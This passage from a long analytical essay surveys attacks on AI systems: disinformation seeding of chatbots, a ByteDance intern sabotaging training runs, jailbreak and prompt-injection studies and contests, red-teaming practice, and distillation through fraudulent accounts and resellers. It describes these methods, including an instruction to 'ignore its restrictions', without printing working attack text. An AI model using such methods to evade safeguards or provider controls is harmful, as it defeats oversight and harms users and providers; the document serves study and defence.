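*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) distinguishes two ways the articles could reach a chatbot's answer. A model may learn from them in training, or the chatbot may find them in a web search while composing an answer. Only learning from them in training is poisoning in the strict sense. A web search leaves the model unchanged, and the problem may disappear once the search stops returning the page.

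Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots with false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, got much lower figures. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, repeating each one, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Just four used the site to back up the claim. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

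| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five on obscure details found in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was mostly "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds Pravda because there is little else to find. They argued that successful grooming should produce citations on all kinds of topics. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones meant to get round safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

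The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on topics nobody else has written about. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but reply that Pravda copies everything, whether or not other media have covered it. That is a good argument against careful targeting, but a weaker one against a cruder plan in which the operator publishes everything and lets some of it land on topics without other coverage. Pravda's articles cost so little to produce that the operator would not need to select topics.

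### What the 2026 audits add

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71% of its 128, including answers that added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

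The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different Russian outlet. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them.

In the largest study, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked four AI assistants questions that ordinary voters might ask about that year's Latvian election. The researchers, at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers and counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence. Such sources appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 44 of the 4,531 citations of such sources, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The assistants much more often cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign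 ministry and the state outlet Sputnik.

Two months earlier, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had called deliberate poisoning the most likely explanation. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на кремлевские источники* (2026) reports that he pointed out that a test in another country had not produced similar results. The published study did find the pattern in Sweden, where 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile sources, compared with at most 0.6% in the other languages tested. In Latvia, such citations also did not increase as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian, not a coordinated campaign.

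Their results don't fully fit the data-void explanation either, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. But the studies measured different things. False claims seem to get into answers mainly where nothing contradicts them, while a Russian ministry can appear as a source for a generally accurate answer on a familiar subject. The audits don't show in either case that anyone has changed a model through its training data.

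Evidence of intent is stronger for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files, including a plan for Germany that mentions 200,000 web pages and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. European officials and researchers consider the files genuine, according to Fakty's *Росія намагалася маніпулювати відповідями ШІ* (2026). The plan's target doesn't show what the agency achieved, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

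The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate is rough. For example, the project counts one visit a month for each person who uses chatbots for news. It is not known how many of these answers change anyone's mind.

### The intern at ByteDance

An outsider depends on a developer collecting the poisoned material. Insiders can interfere with training directly, and they know what kinds of tampering their colleagues will mistake for an ordinary fault.

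In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with other people's training runs. He had been there since 2021, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), which also quotes the company's internal notice. Tian gave his own version in a podcast in October 2026, which 杨 (2026) summarises in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. Former colleagues contradicted him in a technical report they published on the afternoon the podcast appeared, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

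| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Actions | Wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training | Stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times | Altered code in several projects so that failures looked like equipment faults |
| Motive | Anger at how the team shared its resources | Anger at an intern who was stopping other people's programs | Tian's explanation does not fit the facts |

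The colleagues object that the first project affected used fewer than 100 graphics processors, so its owner was not hoarding computing power. They add that the sabotage wasted processor time instead of freeing it for others. Their report is one side's account, and Tian had not answered it in detail by mid-October. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the named witnesses and found that two of them were joint first authors on one of the affected projects, which put them in a position to know what happened but also gave them a grievance.

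Chinese media called the affair "poisoning", which Tian rejects. Stopping a program or altering its code can also ruin a model or waste the work that went into it, though neither is poisoning in the strict sense.

The sabotage took little money, since the company supplied the computers and Tian says he had GPT write the program. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company.

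The damage is also in dispute. ByteDance said that its products were unaffected and that rumours of losses above $10 million were greatly exaggerated. The former colleagues describe months of disruption to two projects and to some of the staff who maintained the computers. They say they caught Tian in the act on 30 July, more than four months after the first unexplained failures.

### Checking the data or checking the people

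A defender can look for poison in the data without knowing who put it there. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each new email and discarded any email that made the filter much worse. The test caught every email in the attack that used a whole dictionary and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a rival's bid, because the damage appears only when the bid arrives. Similarly, a developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger may see no damage to measure.

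Filters that remove suspicious documents also have to be very good if an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned ones. A filter that catches 99% of them still lets 250 through if the attacker publishes 25,000. Pravda publishes that many articles in less than three days, although its articles are propaganda and contain no known triggers. Another defense is to keep training the model on clean data, which may eventually remove some backdoors.

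Other defences depend on who supplied the material. A developer who records each document's provenance (where it came from and when) can later exclude a source or remove its documents. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's web search, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. Provenance can also help readers, but Defence24 reported that only 42 of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

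The owner of a system that accepts outside data can review contributors as well as contributions. A service like VirusTotal could treat a burst of near-identical files as one file, or give less weight to uploads from new accounts. A chatbot like Tay could learn only from conversations that a person has checked, though this would be slow and remove much of the appeal of a bot that learns in public. Companies that buy fine-tuning data can vet the contractors and have several people label the same examples.

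Limiting access rights would have helped ByteDance more than vetting, which would have done little because the intern had worked there for about three years. Tian's own account implies that at least two interns could stop other people's programs. Letting researchers change only their own jobs and files, and requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code, would have given an angry colleague fewer opportunities for sabotage and made it easier to trace. Tian also says that he complained to his superiors without result before he acted. If that is true, a manager might have prevented the sabotage by settling the quarrel over computing time, without any technical defence.

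## Who tries to break chatbots, and why

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce something its maker has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime. Many jailbreaks consist of ordinary sentences, so anyone who can type can attempt one. Attackers learn within seconds whether they have succeeded. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave millions of people a chatbot to attack, and some soon began posting screenshots of its failures.

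### The first hobbyists

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who try to break chatbots. The researchers first approached those who posted most in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The participants included employees of Microsoft and Google, PhD students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four of them agreed to be interviewed.

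The study used grounded theory, a method of building an explanation from interviews when too little is known to test a hypothesis. Researchers tag passages in the transcripts, group the tags into categories and use the results to guide the next interviews. They stop when further interviews add little. The study's almost 27 hours of recordings yielded 265 tags. One interviewee joined the team to help with the tagging. This gave the team an insider's knowledge, but it also meant that one of the people under study helped describe the others. Researchers can use this method to identify motives, but not to measure how common they are.

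Most participants attacked chatbots in their own time because they enjoyed it. Some were curious about what a model would do, and one described getting trapped for an hour or two in something he had not meant to try. Another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were also worried about the technology. One wanted people to see that a clever opponent could break OpenAI's safeguards immediately, so that nobody would believe the company had its models under control.

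Work and status also motivated some participants. A few belonged to professional red teams, which have permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and one hoped his experiments would get him hired. Others liked the attention, including one whose post of a comic rewrite by ChatGPT reached about 100,000 people.

A typical attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Participants borrowed freely from each other and were careful to give credit. One participant thought the whole scene might be a dozen active people on Twitter. Even a professional red team, whose methods came from academic research on older models, started over by doing what Twitter users were doing.

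Inie and colleagues define this activity, which they call LLM red teaming, as manual, collaborative and non-malicious. They describe it as non-malicious largely because they looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. Unlike these hobbyists, who gain an audience by publishing a jailbreak, a fraudster who depends on one has a reason to hide it, because the company may block it once it is public.

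A hobbyist can post a forbidden recipe as a joke whether or not it would work, but a criminal needs it to be correct. Participants made a related distinction between harm to the person typing and harm to others. Someone who spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into an insult is unlikely to be hurt by it, but leaking another person's private information can still harm that person, even if it took twenty messages to extract.

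### Beginners and self-described experts

To find out how well people other than practised hobbyists would do, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. They recruited 46 novices, who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less on a scale of 1 to 10, and 46 experts, who rated it higher. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made four groups of 23.

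Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as many times as they wanted and stop at any time, and each received a $15 gift card no matter how well they did.

| First approaches | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in the forbidden request as it stood | 39 of 46 | 11 of 46 |
| Imitated known jailbreaks | Not reported | 41 of 46 |

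The plain requests all failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, and these failed too. The paper charts the final results but doesn't state each group's success rate. Experts more often got detailed answers and multiple successes, while some novices never got past a refusal. But many novices succeeded, and the researchers concluded that people could often produce a jailbreak regardless of expertise.

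Much of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing what to copy. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums for another part of the study, so there was plenty of material. Experts often reused keywords, and even the names of fictional AI models, from prompts they had seen. The novices' prompts were more varied. Some novices came up with a kind of pretext that the researchers had not found online, and everyone who used it succeeded at least once.

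Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, but with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. A fully automated program did much better. It rewrote 766 prompts that had failed for participants and got 729 to work.

The division into novices and experts is rough, because people rated themselves and few chose 8 or above. GPT-3.5 was also much easier to fool than recent models, and writing a fake news story is a mild request. The study shows that a determined beginner could get past the safeguards of that time, but a beginner today might need more skill or a better prompt to copy.

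### Contestants against published defences

Harder targets attract more practised attackers, especially if there is a prize. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers, who included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants.

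The contest dealt with prompt injection, which malware authors also use when they address a comment to a language model. Contestants planted text in material that an AI assistant would read, to make the assistant carry out their task while it worked for its user. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The top seven shared $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner. The shortest successful text in each challenge earned another $200.

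The researchers compared the contestants with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. In the search, a language model wrote attacks and revised them up to 800 times. The search succeeded in 69% of the cases, and in all 29 at least one contestant did. However, this compares a single run of a program with up to several hundred people. Only three contestants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two cases more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

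In research on images, simple programs that follow the gradient broke defences far more effectively than any person could. These programs are less reliable on text, because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell them about every defence in place.

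### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a published list of attacks that worked on earlier models. They can build the defence with such attacks in mind, and sometimes train it on them, but a fixed list can't adapt to the defence as a person will by trying another attack when a familiar one fails.

The figures for GPT-5 Mini, one of the models in the study, show how misleading such a list can be. The fixed test used a standard attack text that comes with a public set of tasks for AI assistants:

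| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 0% | 69% |
| Running the model twice and comparing its actions | 0% | 71% |
| Screening the text with a detector | 0% | 49% |
| Marking which text to trust | 0% | 47% |

The unprotected model already looks perfect on the fixed test, so the test cannot show whether any of the defences helps. In the search, the first two defences made little difference and the last two made some. The detector reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 72% to 54%.

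Results from human contestants also need careful interpretation, because success rates in an open contest depend on who took part and where they spent their time. For one model, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the marking defence and 43.7% with it. The marks probably did not help the attackers. Contestants may have practised on the unprotected version first, or stronger contestants may have made more of the attempts on the protected one.

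### Larger contests and prizes

The AI security company Gray Swan runs a similar contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week round, probably held in late 2025, with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. Participants attacked 13 models and had to make an AI agent do something harmful, usually without any sign of it in the agent's final answer.

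They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts spread over 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be

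1 − 0.995^324 ≈ 80%

and participants would have broken about 30 of the 37. In fact they broke 13. Attempts were not spread evenly, and some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so successes piled up where somebody had found a weakness. The average rate therefore makes the model look too safe in those 13 scenarios and perhaps too weak in the rest.

A few people accounted for much of the success. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and each of the first four groups came from a single participant. One participant's template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Many people can therefore use one skilled person's prompt if it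 becomes public.

The prizes have grown since then. Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company that is helping to pay for a later round. In October, Gray Swan relaunched the contest with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). OpenAI offers up to $50,000, more than the whole earlier prize fund, to anyone who finds a jailbreak that consistently gets restricted biological information out of its latest model. It has made this programme permanent, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

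The rules of these competitions reward different behaviour. A prize for the shortest text encourages people to polish an attack that already works, while a prize for a universal jailbreak encourages them to look for one general weakness rather than many small ones. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could also switch between models and scenarios, so they could move on from difficult targets. The organisers hid the models' names to keep participants from favouring or avoiding a particular company.

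### Red teaming as a job

Many people now red team chatbots as part of their work or studies. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse the collections of prompts that developers use to test their models. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study describes academic practice better than company practice.

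Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, with the goal of finding as many failures as possible. The other two saw it as recognising offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen tested only single messages, although a harmful exchange may develop over a long conversation. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

Ten participants reused existing collections, often because others in their field had done so and they wanted comparable results. This is one reason fixed tests stay in use. Anyone who reuses a collection also inherits its definition of harm and its gaps. One participant found that a collection of more than 100 labelled harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels.

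Deciding whether an attack has succeeded can be difficult. If a chatbot answers a request for bomb-making instructions with nonsense, some testers count the attack as a success because the chatbot did not refuse, while others count it as a failure because the answer is useless. One participant could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Many testers leave these decisions to a language model because there are too many answers to read. One competition, for example, produced more than two million conversations. But the model may score the same prompt differently on different occasions.

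Instructions can also affect what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. The testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some organisers paid testers a fixed amount, some had them compete for prizes, and some appealed to their wish to make AI safer. The instructions ranged from a request to make the AI behave badly to long lists of prohibited content.

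The researchers then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, produced 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7% vs 14.4%) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1% vs 18.7%). Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones.

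The results for examples and definitions are weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because they come from comparing five original texts that also differed in many other ways. The researchers did vary how precisely the instructions named the harm, and that had a small effect overall. It mattered more for one well-guarded model, where attacks aimed at "physical harm" in general succeeded 13.9% of the time and those aimed at a narrower harm about 5%. Human testers might react differently. Still, a company that reports few failures should publish its instructions, because what it asked testers to look for may partly explain why they found so few.

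The work can be distressing. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking what their models had written, and they warn that people who review automated attacks see much the same material as people who write attacks by hand. They did not measure the effects of reading it. Content moderators, who do comparable work, have sued employers over it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States who said the job had damaged their mental health.

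### Are volunteers a fair substitute for criminals?

The hobbyists, students and contestants in these studies, and the paid volunteers who played spammers, did not intend to hurt anyone, so they may not represent people who do. A contestant chooses targets for points and can fail a hundred times without losing an account or attracting the police. In Gray Swan's contest, contestants could also read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action the agent had to take, information that a criminal would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

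The usual reply is that a contest shows which attacks are possible. If a student can make an agent leak a file, a thief who uses the same words will get the same file, whatever the student intended. The inventor's motives matter even less when others can copy the prompt, as most of the self-described experts did.

This reply works better for attacks that succeed than for attacks that fail. Criminals may break a model that nobody in a contest broke, because they may have more to gain. Split equally among the 464 participants, $40,000 would have come to about $86 each, which is less than two hours' pay at $50 an hour. A gang that expects to steal a million dollars can afford to keep trying for months.

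An attack's success in a contest also doesn't show that criminals will use it. They may prefer a model without safeguards or a method that needs no chatbot, and a jailbroken answer may be too inaccurate to be worth the trouble. Contests are a good way to find weaknesses, but to decide which ones to fix first, a company also needs records of what people have tried on its own service.

### Bans, contracts and safe harbours

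Uninvited testers take some risks. To find out whether a chatbot will produce forbidden material, they have to ask for it, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. A participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that OpenAI had banned his lab from its API after flagging the lab's red-teaming research. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models, received no answer and left those models out. Independent research may therefore concentrate on models that anyone can download, even if far more people use closed ones.

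A ban may be the most likely penalty, but testers also worry about lawsuits and about laws against unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and because it was written with software flaws in mind, it is less clear how it applies to someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers.

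In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed that companies offer two kinds of safe harbour to people who test their models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue these testers, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because an automatic system may close an account long before a lawyer sees the case.

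It is difficult to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers. Most of the attackers whose prompts Talos examined had simply told the model they had permission. A company could let universities or another independent body vouch for testers in advance, but this would leave out hobbyists like those Inie and colleagues interviewed. It could also restore accounts on appeal, after checking whether the person had reported the flaw and kept harmful output private. This would include hobbyists, but their work would be interrupted first. Neither arrangement would protect someone who produced material that is illegal to possess for any purpose.

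Companies that offer bounties avoid the problem by choosing the testers. OpenAI's biology programme requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, according to NDTV. Participants get permission to attack the model and perhaps a large reward, but they give up some freedom to tell the public what they found.

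## Organised groups that copy models or resell stolen access

Teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does little to stop a company from copying it. The company needs a great many permitted answers, such as working code and solved maths problems, whereas people who break chatbots usually want a forbidden answer.

### Model extraction on paper

In the usual technical version of model extraction, one attacker can query a model f but cannot see inside it. The attacker sends up to Q inputs, where Q is the query budget, and uses the answers to build a copy, g. Researchers then try both models on new inputs and score the copy by how often it matches the original:

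agreement = share of test inputs for which g(x) = f(x)

The better attack is the one that reaches a given agreement with fewer queries.

An attacker can copy a simple model with few queries. Suppose a spam filter has a starting score, adds a score for each of 500 words that appears in a message, and reports the total. A blank message reveals the starting score, and each one-word message then reveals that word's score, so 501 queries are enough to copy the filter exactly. Language models have billions of parameters, which outsiders can't work out this way, so copiers instead train a new model on the original's answers (distillation).

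An attacker who copies a model to practise evasion needs the copy to agree with the original, because the copy is useful only if it makes the same mistakes. A company that wants to sell a chatbot has no use for those mistakes. It wants particular skills that customers will pay for, and would be happy if its model outperformed the original.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. It added that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation, according to The News International. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters'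 requests for comment.

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
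| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Some of this activity differs from the extraction problem in the papers. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers and used the grades to train its own model. A model trained this way need not match Claude's style or answers. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax seems to have wanted whichever model was best at the time, whereas the attacker in the papers copies one fixed model.

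Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and technical details of the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Its post does not include the logs, so outsiders can't check the count or how Anthropic decided which exchanges were meant for training. Anthropic competes with the three developers and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which the post defends.

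Other companies have reported similar activity, though they also have commercial interests. According to Just Security, Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models. Microsoft researchers noticed as early as 2024 that people allegedly connected to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier gains. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, had them translated, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. DeepSeek's alleged total, the smallest in the table, is about 30 times the number of answers that project selected.

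### Six companies and two governments

The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote of coordinated campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

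On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. They called distillation a legitimate technique but objected to misusing accounts and trying to get round providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

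Chinese officials had already answered that point in private, at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official gave this account to Reuters.

The Chinese side has a good case that distillation is ordinary. It is common around the world and not itself illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Some Chinese researchers have also been open about using American models. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers published a paper describing how they used two OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Reuters found that in its documents the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell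 companies to distil American models.

The American case is stronger on how some developers allegedly obtained the models' output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Opening accounts under false names to get round these rules is different from distilling one's own model, even if the training method is identical.

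The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, which only the Chinese developers can do.

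Americans who want action disagree about how long the benefit of distillation lasts. Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese developers lock in the gains from each generation of American models they distil.

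### The people who sell access

Since Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, many people there buy access to Claude from resellers called "transfer stations", which pass requests on through their own accounts. According to ChinaTalk, the resellers advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao, and some charge as little as 10% of the official price. ChinaTalk criticises Anthropic and the US government for treating this market as if a few AI companies had built it for distillation. Lawfare lists the market's customers as professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and smaller resellers, as well as companies that distil models.

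Anthropic's own description partly supports the criticism. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A student seeking help with an assignment may therefore share an account with a company collecting training data. The student makes the company harder to spot and helps pay for the network. Customers who hired crowds on Weibo also bought many small actions through a middleman, but the Weibo workers knew what they were helping to promote.

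Resellers can charge so little partly because some use stolen credentials or secretly supply a different model from the one the customer paid for. Some also keep their customers' requests and the answers and sell them as training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. A developer could buy those records and distil Claude without querying it. The requests would have come from thousands of people with real tasks, so Anthropic could not recognise them as part of a distillation campaign. The developer risks buying a weaker model's answers that a dishonest reseller has labelled as Claude's.

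In the technical problem, the attacker has to produce every query, and the query budget measures the attacker's effort. A copier who uses resellers can instead pay other people to set up the false accounts and produce the queries.

### What a query limit does

A common defence against extraction is to limit how many queries each account can send. If a copier needs N answers, controls k accounts and can send L queries a day from each, collecting the answers takes

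N / (k × L) days

Suppose a company wants 16 million answers, roughly the total that Anthropic reported:

| Daily limit per account | With one account | With 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 years | 16 hours |
| 100 | 438 years | 7 days |
| 10 | 4,380 years | 67 days |

Even the loosest query limit works against a single attacker, but a group with 24,000 accounts can divide the queries among them. To make copying the model take a year, the provider would have to limit each account to fewer than two queries a day, and honest customers would leave long before the limit got that low.

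The 16 million exchanges average about 667 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Moonshot's accounts averaged more. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which is at least 3,400 per account. A limit on each account's total use would have hindered Moonshot more than a copier who spread the work evenly, but Moonshot could have got more accounts.

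A provider can make copying more expensive by raising the price of a false account or closing it sooner. Suppose each account costs the copier $5 and lasts for 667 exchanges before the provider closes it. The 24,000 accounts then cost $120,000, or about three quarters of a cent per answer. If stricter identity checks raise the price of an account to $50, the total rises to $1.2 million. If the provider also closes each account after 67 exchanges, the copier needs ten times as many accounts and pays about $12 million. These prices are invented, but the calculation shows why Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the most common routes for setting up false accounts.

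Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Once a provider knows that a hundred accounts belong together, it can apply one limit to the whole group or close all the accounts at once. It has to be careful, because students on the same course may also send similar questions at similar times.

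The September advisory recommends that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Altered answers could mislead a copier, as the noisy spam filter misled its participants, and could similarly harm honest users. If the provider wrongly suspected a programmer, that programmer would pay for bad code and not know why it was bad. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that would make answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

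A provider can enforce its contract terms against a customer it can identify and take to court, but a reseller may have signed up under a false name, and the reseller's customers may never have seen the terms. This is partly why the dispute moved from companies' terms of use to talks between governments.

### Storm-2139

A provider has firmer legal ground when someone steals access. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone had stolen a customer's API key for an AI image generator and was using it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer's software to the service. Microsoft says that it cancelled the key but that more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

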